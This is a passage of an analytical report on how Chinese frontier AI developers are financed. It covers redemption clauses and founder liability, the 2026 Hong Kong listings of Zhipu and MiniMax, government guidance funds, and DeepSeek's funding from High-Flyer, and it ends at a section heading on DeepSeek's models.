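Redemption clauses have become somewhat less common. *Wave of Litigation Exits in the Primary Market* (Yue, 2024) cites Han Kun's finding that 91.5% of its 2023 deals included one. By 2025 the share had fallen to 79.7%, the lowest in nine years. Han Kun suggests three reasons. Some early investors skip the clause to close a deal quickly and expect to negotiate one in a later round. Well-known lawsuits have also made founders warier, and more of the deals now involve companies in the United States, where investors use such rights less.

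The clauses differ between companies that raise money through a Chinese entity and those that use an offshore holding company. The last three rows of the table count only contracts with a redemption clause.

| Han Kun's deals in 2025 | Chinese entity | Offshore holding company |
|---|---|---|
| Contract includes a redemption clause | 87% | 66% |
| A missed listing deadline allows redemption | 81% | 89% |
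| Only the company has to pay | 10% | 34% |
| The founder may have to pay | About 88% | About 64% |

Dollar funds have traditionally invested through offshore companies and yuan funds through Chinese ones. As well as reducing the supply of money, the retreat of dollar funds therefore probably pushed founders towards contracts that put more of the risk on them. Lawyers at Zhong Lun found redemption clauses in over 90% of deals and founder liability in about two thirds of those. Their figures cover only one law firm's deals, but other estimates are similar.

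### What founders risk and what investors recover

Founders became liable partly because Chinese law makes it difficult for a company to buy back its own shares. ECGI's *Redemption Rights in Chinese VC Deals*, by the legal scholar Kailiang Ma, explains that the company must first reduce its capital. To do this, it has to notify creditors, which typically takes 45 days, and get shareholders' approval, which now often has to be unanimous. These rules protect creditors, but they also let a struggling company's founders and other shareholders block repayment. Courts have been more willing to enforce founders' personal promises. The venture investor Kuang (2024) describes how investors asked for such promises as a workaround, even though founders often lacked the money to keep them.

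A founder who cannot repay investors may lose personal assets, face travel restrictions and end up on a national credit blacklist. China has no comprehensive personal bankruptcy law, so the debt may last for life. In a case Yue describes, the film company Galloping Horse missed a listing deadline at the end of 2013, and its founder, Li Ming, died soon afterwards. An investor sued his widow in 2016, and the courts held her liable, treating the obligation as a marital debt.

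Many founders signed these contracts without expecting to pay. Slashdot's *Chinese Venture Capitalists Force Failed Founders On To Debtor Blacklist* quotes one founder who said investors had "verbally promised they wouldn't enforce them" and had kept that promise in 2017 and 2018. Founders now often negotiate a cap on what they owe, such as the value of their own shares in the company.

Investors usually win in court but seldom recover all their money. The Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners analysed hundreds of decisions and found that courts supported investors in over 82% of disputes. Investors got everything back in only 4.62%, according to Caixin, and people in the industry estimate that fewer than one company in five can pay after losing. Some fund managers sue mainly to show limited partners that they have tried to recover the money. Shenzhen Capital, a large investor backed by the city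 government, advertised for lawyers in at least 41 disputes from the start of 2023, 35 of them over buybacks.

A Supreme People's Court judge has added to the urgency by suggesting, in an unofficial opinion, that investors should use their buyback rights within six months of a missed deadline. Supporters say this spares companies years of uncertainty. Critics fear investors will rush to claim money they might otherwise have left in the company. By February 2026, Chinese funds were under pressure to use the clauses in a "reasonable" manner, according to Caixin's *Why China’s Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026).

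A clause that seldom returns the full investment can still change what a founder does. A founder who may lose a home in year five has good reason to choose work that brings in revenue by year four over research that might earn money in year seven. Investors could plausibly slow frontier research this way, but the court and contract figures do not measure the effect because they cover venture deals of every kind. A direct test would compare model start-ups with and without such clauses, but most of the contracts are private.

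### What American investors get instead

American venture contracts rely mainly on a liquidation preference, which entitles investors to their money back before founders receive anything if the company is sold or closes. Suppose again that a fund invests 100 million yuan, and five years later a buyer pays only 60 million for the company. Under a standard liquidation preference, the fund takes all 60 million, and the founder receives nothing but owes nothing. Under a Chinese redemption clause, the fund could claim 140 million, and a founder with unlimited liability might owe the remaining 80 million. Chinese investors commonly have liquidation preferences too, so the redemption right gives them additional protection.

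Some American contracts do include redemption rights, but they are much weaker. The company pays only if it would remain solvent, and founders do not normally guarantee the debt. Ma cites a Delaware case, *Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. Oak Hill Capital Partners*, in which the court left the redemption right in place but examined how a controlling investor had used it. Investors may redeem their shares, but not by sacrificing other shareholders' interests to raise the cash. Kuang observes that redemption clauses in yuan contracts have no similar condition to prevent repayment from harming the company's operations.

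American founders also face pressure from investors, who usually pay in stages, hold board seats and can refuse to fund the next round. A laboratory that disappoints them may run out of money and close. But its founder can usually start another company, while a Chinese founder on a debtor blacklist may not be able to. This difference matters because most new approaches in the field fail.

### Two start-ups leave the race

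China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, about 40% of the world's total, according to Wang. Investors had therefore been willing to fund many newcomers after ChatGPT, despite their caution. The companies had more trouble earning the money back than raising it. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) treats the resulting price war and the poaching of researchers as central to how mid-sized AI companies lost ground.

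The investor and computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in 2023. In October 2024 it released Yi-Lightning, a model it said had cost about $3 million to train. Three months later, Lee told the Chinese outlet LatePost that the company would stop pursuing the largest models, because only big technology companies could afford them. 01.AI formed a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business and turned to smaller models and business applications.

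Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, had run the search company Sogou. Baichuan raised 5 billion yuan in July 2024 and later concentrated on medical AI. In an April 2025 letter to staff, Wang acknowledged that the company had spread its efforts too widely. A lack of willing investors does not fully explain the change. Zhipu spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, and Baichuan's 5 billion would have covered more than two years at that rate.

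Lee's explanation was about the cost of training, which he compared with what large companies could spend. Neither founder gave redemption clauses as the main reason. The clauses may have made both founders less willing to take risks, but the price war would have been a good reason to stop even without them.

Four of the six start-ups kept competing while raising money in the same market. DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026 and trained frontier models without any risk of redemption. This fits the idea that freedom from impatient investors helps, but DeepSeek also had a wealthy founder and a large stock of chips.

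### Zhipu and MiniMax before their listings

Zhipu, formally Knowledge Atlas Technology, owed its investors far more than it had in the bank. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* records 10.07 billion yuan of financial instruments issued to investors, mostly shares they could redeem in certain circumstances. Some of these investors were funds backed by city governments. The investors had not all asked for their money, but Zhipu's 2.26 billion yuan in cash would have covered less than a quarter of the total. Not counting new money raised, the value of these obligations rose by 937 million yuan in 2025, and Zhipu had to record the increase as a loss.

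Zhipu nevertheless increased its research and development spending by 45% that year, to 3.18 billion yuan. This was more than four times its revenue, and the company had a potential debt that it could not have paid. Its spending is strong evidence that redemption clauses do not by themselves stop frontier research.

The table compares Zhipu's results with those in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

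| | Zhipu, 2024 | Zhipu, 2025 | MiniMax, 2024 | MiniMax, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 million yuan | 724 million yuan | $31 million | $79 million |
| Loss | 2.96 billion yuan | 4.72 billion yuan | $465 million | $1.87 billion |
| Adjusted loss | 2.47 billion yuan | 3.18 billion yuan | $244 million | $251 million |

MiniMax's headline loss quadrupled to $1.87 billion in 2025, but its adjusted loss barely changed. The adjustment removes $1.62 billion of share-based pay, listing costs and losses on financial liabilities. Those liabilities can include investors' preferred shares. When a company becomes more valuable, so do its preferred shares, and accounting rules require it to record the increase as a loss. The headline loss is therefore a poor guide to how much MiniMax spent on models. In 2024 it spent $189 million on research and development, about six times its revenue.

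Zhipu and MiniMax earn their money differently. Zhipu made 74% of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. Its thousands of institutional customers included public bodies, and no single customer accounted for more than a tenth of revenue. Such installations bring in money quickly, but they need staff to adapt and maintain them. The gross margin on installations fell from 66% to 49% as Zhipu put more resources into delivery. If investors' deadlines pushed Zhipu towards this work, they may have drawn some engineers away from research. MiniMax depended more on consumer products, such as the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo.

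The two companies also had different shareholders. MiniMax's investors included the game company miHoYo, Alibaba, Tencent and the private funds Hillhouse, HongShan and IDG, according to Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%* (2026). Both companies kept training large models, so whether their shareholders were private or state-backed does not seem to have been decisive.

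### What the listings changed

On January 8, 2026, Zhipu became the world's first large language model developer to list on a stock exchange. The listing automatically turned its redeemable instruments into ordinary equity. Zhipu's debts had exceeded its assets by 8.1 billion yuan at the end of 2025. The conversion alone would have turned that deficit into about 2 billion yuan of equity, and the company also raised roughly 4.5 billion yuan from new shareholders. MiniMax listed the next day and raised $619 million, and its share price more than doubled.

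This was possible because, since 2023, Hong Kong's exchange has let specialist technology companies list before they meet its usual financial tests. A commentary carried by Stockopedia argued that both companies went public unusually early because tension between the United States and China had reduced venture funding. In this account, the research continued with money from stock-market investors, who also took on risks that are hard to measure.

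Public investors were eager to take the risk. Investors in Hong Kong applied for about 1,160 times the Zhipu shares set aside for them, according to Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. This figure exaggerates demand, because 11 large investors who committed in advance bought most of the offering. Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026) later reported that the shares had risen 1,717% since the listing and that Zhipu's market value was $119 billion, more than a thousand times its 2025 revenue.

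Zhipu intended to spend about 70% of the proceeds from its Hong Kong IPO on research into general-purpose models from 2026 to 2028, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, mainly for model development, and that MiniMax was exploring a listing there too. The Shanghai sale would cover nearly five years of research at Zhipu's 2025 rate of spending.

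### Research risk or proven names

Private investors also invested larger sums in 2026. In January, Moonshot raised $700 million at a valuation of $10 billion, and StepFun reportedly raised $717 million. Yet total investment in Chinese AI companies remained below its 2021 peak. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, cites PitchBook figures of $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, compared with $23.3 billion in 2021. The two January rounds together equalled about 13% of a typical recent year's total. The median deal grew from $4 million in 2020 to $7.4 million in 2026.

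Moonshot and StepFun had already shown that they could build competitive models, as had Zhipu and MiniMax by the time they listed. Their investors accepted the risk that the next model might fail or never make a profit, but did not take the risk of backing an unknown team that might be unable to train one.

Investors still back unproven companies in other parts of AI. Seed and other very early rounds made up 41% of Han Kun's deals in 2025. AI software and hardware accounted for 40% of its deals, up from 26% a year earlier, and nearly half of those AI deals were in hardware, including robots. Wang counts 610 funding rounds for Chinese start-ups in embodied AI in the first nine months of 2025, worth about 50 billion yuan. She attributes much of this rush to investors following the government's choice of priority sectors.

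The average funding round in embodied AI was about 82 million yuan, which is much too small for a new frontier laboratory. Zhipu spent nearly 39 times as much on research in 2025. A young robotics company can build a prototype with 82 million yuan, but a new model company could not pay for the experiments that come before a large training run. Chinese venture investors thus seem willing to risk small sums on newcomers and large sums on companies with a track record. This helps existing laboratories and makes it hard for new ones to join them without a wealthy backer. DeepSeek had its hedge fund, and Dai Jifeng's AGI venture has the investment company Shanda.

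More money may already be speeding up research. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that lower costs and investors' enthusiasm are helping Chinese developers move to models with over a trillion parameters. But several of the companies it names, including Alibaba and Xiaomi, fund their models from other businesses, and DeepSeek released its first trillion-parameter model before closing its first outside funding round. The larger models would probably have appeared without the investment boom, although fewer companies might have built them.

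After Zhipu listed, money no longer seems to have been its tightest constraint. The company reported a shortage of computing power from February 2026. It had raised its API prices by 83% since the end of 2025, and customers still wanted more than it could supply.

If AI shares fall, investors in Zhipu, which is listed, can sell their shares to someone else, but they cannot make the company buy them back or pursue its founders for the difference. Research can therefore continue for as long as the company has cash. But if the shares lose half their value, the company must issue twice as many to raise the same amount. Zhipu and MiniMax both expect to need more money. In August 2026, MiniMax asked its shareholders to renew its authority to issue shares. The money Zhipu raised in January would pay for only about 17 months of research at its 2025 rate, and less if spending keeps growing. A long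 slump would hurt private start-ups more, because their investors could miss the chance to sell in a listing and would still have the right to demand repayment.

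## Government guidance funds: how state money chooses AI companies

State-owned investors now supply most of the new money in Chinese venture capital, which lets officials influence which AI companies get funded. Their best-known instruments are government guidance funds, which use public money to attract other investors and usually run for 10 to 20 years, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*.

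Many government guidance funds exist because of an accounting rule. After China revised its budget law in 2014, higher authorities could take back subsidies that a local government had left unspent for more than two years. KrASIA reports that local officials urgently needed somewhere to put the money and turned to guidance funds. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that local governments created an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018. The pace has since halved because the economy slowed and the rules became stricter.

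### How much money the state commits

By the end of 2024, investors had committed 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) to guidance funds, though Wang cautions that they had not necessarily paid it. The total also includes funds for infrastructure partnerships between governments and companies. Excluding these, 2,023 funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, against a combined target of 10.39 trillion.

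Wang puts the state's share of new money from limited partners in 2024 at 82%, while the data firm Zerone puts it at 88.8%, or 1.13 trillion of 1.27 trillion yuan, according to Laoyaoba. Zerone counted only institutional investors, not individuals, which may explain part of the difference. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites Zerone figures of just under 79% for 2021 and more than 90% for 2025.

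Guidance funds provided only 230 billion yuan in 2024, about 18% of Zerone's total. The rest of the state money came from other government vehicles and state-controlled institutions. The state's share rose partly because other investors left. Institutions committed about 60% as much in 2024 as in 2020.

The national AI fund's 60 billion yuan is small beside these totals. The industry and finance ministries set up the fund in January 2025, days after the United States tightened its chip export rules. Part of the money came from the Big Fund, the state's investment fund for the chip industry. Guozhi, a state-backed firm in Shanghai, manages the AI fund. The AI fund invests in early-stage companies across the industry, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving cars, so only part of its money can go to model developers. It has since taken a stake in DeepSeek.

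Less than a year later, the NDRC and the finance ministry launched a national venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan, which covers AI, chips, quantum technology, biotechnology and other priority industries. They hope it will attract a trillion yuan from regional governments and private investors over its lifetime. Official documents call such outside money "social capital". The term includes money from state-owned companies and banks, according to a translator's note to the General Office of the State Council's (2025) guidelines for government investment funds. A fund could therefore meet a target for social capital without any private investment.

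### From a ministry to a company

The finance ministry puts money into the 100 billion yuan venture fund, whose management company passes it to three regional funds. These cover the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area in the south. The regional funds invest in smaller funds, typically run by private venture firms, and those firms buy shares in companies. Other investors add their own money and conditions along the way.

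Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of government venture money went into other funds first. They had to trace the investments through as many as four layers to connect over 90% of the money to companies that make something.

The central ministries want progress in priority industries. They delegate the choice of companies to regional governments and private firms because these know the industries better and can bring in more capital.

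Regional and city officials want jobs, tax revenue and new factories for their own area. Liang Sumin, a partner at Inno Investment Bank, told KrASIA that many state investments need approval at a "secretary-level meeting", where officials weigh the risks as well as the likely results. Officials often attach a local reinvestment requirement, known as *fantou*, which obliges those who take the money to bring investment back to the area. Futian, a Shenzhen district with a reputation for easy terms, asks fund managers to bring in investment equal to 50% of the money they take. Beijing's eight industry funds made 167 investments by late 2024, and nearly a fifth involved a company or project moving to the city.

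These officials are also afraid of losing state assets. The chairman of Govtor Capital, a state investor in Jiangsu province, once said that his staff earned 300,000 to 400,000 yuan a year, while people doing the same work in the private market earned 5 to 10 million. Such an employee would gain little income from a successful investment but could face personal consequences for a failed one. The safest choice is a company that other respected investors have already backed, because the decision is then harder to call reckless. China Daily (2025) also reported that a lack of liability protection had held fund managers back.

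The private manager wants a share of the profits and enough satisfied investors to raise another fund. Because the state controls so much of the available money, a manager can seldom refuse its conditions. According to Wang, some guidance funds ask to approve every investment, and some veto companies or pick them directly. In Caixin Global's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 1)* (2024), Jin Yuhang, who runs a venture firm in Sichuan, complained that he felt like "the Minister of Investment Promotion". State investors make up 90% of his firm's limited partners, according to *Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits* (Yue, 2025).

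A fund registered in Hangzhou in September 2026 also mixes state and private interests. QuantGroup (2026), one of the investors, reports that the fund has 1 billion yuan in subscribed capital for AI companies. Two investors backed by the local government hold 60% of it, and a founding partner of the private firm Jiangmen Ventures represents the managing partner. An affiliate of Zhipu has also invested. The partners have until September 2031 to pay in their money, so until then the fund could have much less cash than its announced size.

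Zhipu has received state money too. The investment company owned by Haidian, the Beijing district that contains Tsinghua University, has direct holdings in Zhipu and ModelBest, both of which have roots at Tsinghua. Local and research interests largely coincide here, since the district wants to keep the companies and the companies want to stay near the researchers. An official in a distant province would have to ask Zhipu to open an office there, which might create local jobs but would do little for its next model.

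### How a 20-year fund produces a four-year deadline

The table combines Wang's account of the time pressure at each level with the typical life of a yuan venture fund.

| Level | Who decides | What they want | How long they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| National fund | Ministries and the fund's management company | Progress in priority industries | 15–20 years |
| Regional or city fund | Local officials and state investment companies | Local growth and no losses to explain | 3–5 years in each post |
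| Venture fund | Private manager, subject to investors' conditions | Profits and money for the next fund | 5–7 years |

In a hypothetical case, a national fund runs from 2026 to 2046. By 2027 a regional fund has chosen a private manager, whose own fund runs for seven years, until 2034. The manager spends the first three years looking for companies. A start-up that receives money in 2030 has four years before the manager has to sell its stake in the company, and a redemption clause may set an earlier deadline. The official who approved the regional fund's investment has probably moved to another post by 2032 and needed to show results before then.

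The national fund can put the proceeds into new venture funds and continue until 2046. A company benefits from this long lifespan only if another fund buys in when the first one exits.

A four-year deadline still allows frontier research, because a company can train several generations of language models in that time. It is a bigger obstacle to work that may produce nothing saleable for a decade, such as BIGAI's attempt to build a machine that learns from a few examples. The deadline can also lead a model company to take on local projects with quick, measurable results, which would take engineers away from research.

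### Whether fund managers want the government's money

Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, tested how private investors regard state money. In late 2019 they worked with Zero2IPO, a provider of data on Chinese venture capital, to survey 688 fund management firms. Each firm rated 20 invented profiles of potential limited partners from 1 to 10. The profiles varied at random in details such as the investor's size, location and government ties.

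The managers knew the profiles were invented, but they had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors. They were also instructed to assume that the investor was already interested, so a low rating meant that the manager did not want the investor rather than that they expected to be turned down.

Colonnelli and colleagues estimated this equation:

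R(i,j) = α(i) + β · G(j) + Σ γ(m) · C(m,j) + e(i,j)

R is manager i's rating of profile j. G equals one if the profile mentions government ties and zero otherwise, so β is the effect of those ties on the rating. Each C is another feature of the profile, α accounts for some managers giving higher or lower ratings in general, and e is the error. The table reports β estimated without α, and including α changes the results only slightly.

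| Government ties | Managers | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Any level | All | −0.114 |
| Central | All | −0.327 |
| Provincial | All | −0.112 |
| Local | All | +0.105 (not statistically significant) |
| Any level | Private | −0.173 |
| Any level | Partly or wholly state-owned | +0.016 (not statistically significant) |

The average effect is small, about 6% of the ratings' standard deviation. But Colonnelli and colleagues compare it with the higher ratings that managers gave large investors, and calculate that it is equivalent to the average manager giving up nearly $70 million of potential investment. They warn that the design is too simple to measure such amounts exactly, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

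The best-performing private managers disliked government investors most. If these managers can turn down state money, it will tend to go to weaker managers, who may choose weaker companies. The market data are consistent with this, since government investors put disproportionately more money into state-owned managers, whose median return was 23% a year, compared with 31% for private ones.

The result for local governments fits less well with the complaints about reinvestment. Managers did not mind local ties, probably because a supportive local government can speed up permits and reduce taxes. In a 2021 follow-up survey of 361 of the firms, managers named local support as the main advantage of government investors and interference in investment decisions as the main drawback. They were less worried about the investors' attitude to risk or time horizon. This is some evidence against the idea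 that state investors are unusually impatient. Chinese private investors are also impatient, so managers may not have noticed much difference.

The experiment's participants were fund managers, not founders, and it did not focus on AI laboratories. It also took place when managers had more choice. In 2019, a manager who disliked state money could look for a private investor instead. By 2025, the state supplied over 90% of commitments, and a manager who refused its money often could not raise a fund at all. Managers may still dislike interference as much, but their dislike now has less influence on where the money goes.

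### What government investment does for AI companies

Beraja and colleagues combined commercial databases with China's business registry and identified 1,863 government venture funds. Between 2000 and 2023, these funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. At the industry level, they put little money into areas that private investors neglected. AI made up 23% of the money that government funds invested and 21% of what private funds invested, and four of the five industries that received the most money were the same for both.

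Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly. When they were chosen, the privately funded companies had produced about three times as much AI software as the government-funded ones. The government-funded companies then grew their software output faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023.

Percentage growth from a low base can be misleading. A company that goes from two programs to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from six to 30 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many programs. Companies with private backing still produced more in total in 2023. Even so, the growth is hard to explain if officials simply waste the money or give it to friends.

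Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both government and private money, about 71% got government money first. Private investment was more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the government money had come through another fund. The difference was greatest for companies with little software of their own.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors learn something from an official choice that they could not easily learn elsewhere. They may learn that the company is good, and they may also learn that it has political support, which is valuable in China whether or not the company's technology works. The same pattern could therefore arise because the state discovers overlooked companies or because private investors follow officials' choices, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

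The study offers only indirect evidence about research on large models. It classifies a company as AI if its registered description includes terms such as robotics, automation or big data, and it counts programs without measuring how capable they are. The government investment averages about $19 million per company, far too little to train frontier models. The data end in 2023, only months after Chinese companies began releasing competitors to ChatGPT.

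The state can also help AI companies as a customer. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied facial recognition companies that won contracts from public security agencies. Some contracts gave companies access to far more data because the agencies had more surveillance video. Companies with data-rich contracts later produced more commercial software than companies with data-poor ones. Both kinds of contract bring money and prestige, so comparing them helps to isolate the value of the data. Beraja and colleagues estimate that government purchases of AI of all kinds total $5.6 billion a year.

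This advantage probably carries over only partly to language models. The police had an enormous number of face images that no private company could collect. Language models learn mainly from text and code, much of which developers can get from the internet without a government contract. Official records could help train specialised models for courts or hospitals, but they would not make up for the advanced chips that frontier developers lack.

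### The language models of 2023

The rush to build language models after ChatGPT is a useful test of whether state money causes herding. According to Wang, China had at least 130 models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical. Wang treats the rush as a case of investors and founders following official priorities.

The dates do not fit this explanation very well. The models appeared within months of ChatGPT, while the national AI fund and the national venture fund came about two years later. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could pay for their own models. Local governments encouraged the rush, and some start-ups had state investors, but companies had an obvious commercial reason to copy a product as widely discussed as ChatGPT, and private investors and managers can follow one another into a market without much help from officials.

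Humanoid robots are a better example of herding that the state set off. In November 2023 the industry ministry described them as a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon published their own plans and set up robotics funds, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. Unitree, a robot maker founded in 2016, had been fairly obscure, but after the ministry's announcement it quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan from investors including Meituan, Shenzhen Capital and a state-backed internet fund.

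Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the competition among language models "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". He had an interest in saying so, because Baidu was competing with the newcomers, but duplication is more wasteful in AI than in most fields. Wang compares AI with electric cars, where about 500 ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 and some 400 later closed, leaving survivors that could compete worldwide. Carmakers could build more factories as the industry grew, but Chinese model developers could not simply order more of Nvidia's best chips. Every chip used to train a redundant model was therefore unavailable to a stronger laboratory.

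The crowded field also had benefits. Competition cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90%, and use on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025 was almost five times that of all of 2024. This mostly sped up adoption. Frontier research benefited more from the number of teams that got a chance, including newcomers such as Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. An official who funded only established companies to prevent duplication might have left Moonshot out.

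Investments in chips and screens are better evidence that the state funds things private investors neglect. Hefei, a city in eastern China, put 10 million yuan into the memory-chip maker CXMT in 2016, when the company had no products or customers. CXMT raised $8.6 billion in its stock market listing in summer 2026, according to City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*. In 2008, Hefei invested 17.5 billion yuan in the screen maker BOE, when the city's annual fiscal revenue was 30 billion yuan. Few private funds would have taken such a risk. However, Hefei is famous because its investments succeeded, and KrASIA describes it as a rare case.

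Investors were already rushing into language models in 2023, so state money was not filling a gap then. It was more useful before the rush, when the Beijing academy trained WuDao, and after it, when private venture money became scarce. The state's chip fund, known as the Big Fund, totals about 687 billion yuan over three phases, more than 11 times the national AI fund. If Chinese factories eventually make enough good AI chips, that spending may do more for frontier research than all the state's stakes in model companies.

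Many local funds have priorities other than frontier research. Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026, and the city's targets for 2030 include hundreds of "vertical" models, which serve a particular industry. State-owned companies in Guangzhou already managed nearly 200 funds that gave priority to AI, with a combined size of over 160 billion yuan, according to Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader*. Such funds can help factories and hospitals adopt AI without paying for any frontier research.

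### Permission to lose money

The central government acknowledges many of these problems. The State Council issued the first national guidelines for government investment funds in January 2025, as Ma reported. It told officials to tolerate normal investment risks and not to judge a fund by the profit or loss of a single project or year. It encouraged rules that protect managers from liability for a failed investment if they did their work properly. It also banned governments from setting up funds to lure companies to their area.

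The guidelines are softer on local reinvestment requirements, which they only encourage governments to reduce or abolish. A city that drops its requirement risks funding jobs elsewhere, so each city has a reason to wait for the others to go first.

Some investors wanted a more radical change. Caixin Global's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 2)* (2025) describes a proposal for a national fund that would raise 1 trillion yuan over five years, invest for at least ten years and give local governments no say in its choices. The national venture fund that Beijing launched later that year is a tenth of that size and still works through regional funds.

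A few districts have changed their practice. In December 2024, shortly before the national guidelines, Futian extended every fund it had invested in by two years. That would turn the four years in the earlier example into six, which would help a start-up that is not ready to list. KrASIA quotes Li Fan, chief executive of the investment firm Fosun Health Capital, as saying that Futian vetoes investments only when they break the rules. Suzhou New District promises immunity to staff who examined a company properly before a state investment in it failed.

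Guangzhou's new AI fund has a minimum return of 4% a year. If the city applies this minimum to the whole fund over its lifetime, successful investments can make up for failed ones. If it checks every year, managers will have trouble holding young companies, whose shares may not rise in value until the next funding round. Annual checks would also go against the national guidelines issued 15 months earlier, under which officials were not to rely on a single year's result.

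Funds raised 1.05 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier (Yue, 2026, *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem*). This increase is weak evidence of tolerance for failure, because 68% of the money went to AI, chips and biotechnology, which officials already favoured. A better test would be whether officials who lose money on a start-up keep their jobs and go on investing, which fundraising totals don't show.

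Other new rules may make the market more cautious. On June 3, 2026, the State Council issued an opinion on private investment funds that requires officials to apply the entry standards strictly. Han Kun explains that provincial governments, or those of a few large cities with similar status, must now assess new managers themselves rather than delegate this to lower levels. That month, no new private equity or venture capital manager registered, for the first time since registration began 12 years earlier. Local regulators want to know who a new manager's investors will be, but investors want to see that the manager can register before they commit. Teams with state-owned or large industrial backers can avoid this problem because they already have investors. Just over a third of managers had state backing in the first half of 2026, and they controlled 71% of the capital. A start-up with an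 unusual approach to AI therefore has few independent funds to approach if the state-backed ones turn it down.

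## DeepSeek: from hedge fund money to state shareholders

High-Flyer, the hedge fund of DeepSeek's founder, paid for the development of V3, R1 and V4, so the company faced no redemption clauses. This makes DeepSeek the best available test of whether ordinary Chinese financing holds back frontier research. That test ended in 2026, when the company raised about 150 billion yuan in two rounds and took on several state-backed shareholders.

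### High-Flyer's money and chips

Liang Wenfeng studied AI at Zhejiang University and founded High-Flyer in 2015. The fund used AI to trade and managed about 100 billion yuan by 2021. It also spent heavily on computing, as 于 (2023) reports in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, which includes an interview with Liang. The fund's first AI supercomputer cost about 200 million yuan and had 1,100 graphics processors. The second cost 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

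Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity. He bought them before the American export controls began. By the spring of 2023, no more than five Chinese companies had over 10,000 advanced graphics processors. DeepSeek therefore started with chips that a new rival could not easily have bought, even with the same money.

High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large models, and it named the new company DeepSeek in May. The fund had recently lost money in a turbulent stock market, and its assets had shrunk by more than a third from a peak of over $12 billion, according to The Edge Singapore. Liang nevertheless told 于 that High-Flyer had an adequate research budget. If necessary, he said, it could redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year.

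Liang had also talked to venture capital firms. He said many were wary of paying for research because they eventually needed to sell their shares and wanted products as soon as possible. Research requires more chips and better staff than copying a known model, because it involves many experiments and comparisons rather than a few training runs. This is only Liang's account of the conversations, but it fits the short lives of Chinese venture funds and the deadlines in their contracts.

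A year later, Liang himself was reluctant to take outside investment. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He blamed the chip bans instead. After R1 made the company famous in January 2025, Tencent and Alibaba were among those that tried to invest, according to GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*. Liang feared that outsiders would interfere in DeepSeek's decisions. He was especially wary of government-linked investors, who might make the company appear to be under Beijing's influence. He owned 84% of the company, according to Tech.co's *DeepSeek Is Avoiding Investors, Fears Outside Influence*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

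### Research without product targets

DeepSeek inherited much of its culture from High-Flyer, which did not give its staff numerical performance targets. It filled most of its core technical posts with recent graduates. By 2024, its researchers chose their own topics and collaborators and used the company's chips without asking for approval. Managers assigned people and computing power to an idea only once it looked promising.

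One such idea became multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs to process text. A model normally stores a set of numbers for every earlier token so that it can reuse them, and with long texts these numbers fill the chips' memory. A young researcher at DeepSeek had been reviewing how this mechanism had developed and decided to design an alternative. The company formed a team, which spent months making it work. The new method stores a compressed version of the numbers that takes up 5% to 13% as much memory as the common design.

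DeepSeek developed the method without venture capital and used it in its V2 model of May 2024, for which it charged about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said that this still left a small profit. ByteDance, Alibaba and others responded with the price cuts that worsened the prospects of 01.AI and Baichuan, which depended on venture money.

At the time, most Chinese developers built on the architecture of Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. Liang called this reasonable for a company that wanted to sell applications quickly. He said DeepSeek was aiming for AGI and needed designs that would get more out of limited resources. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to model design and training methods, and half to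 less efficient use of data.

### What V3, R1 and V4 contributed

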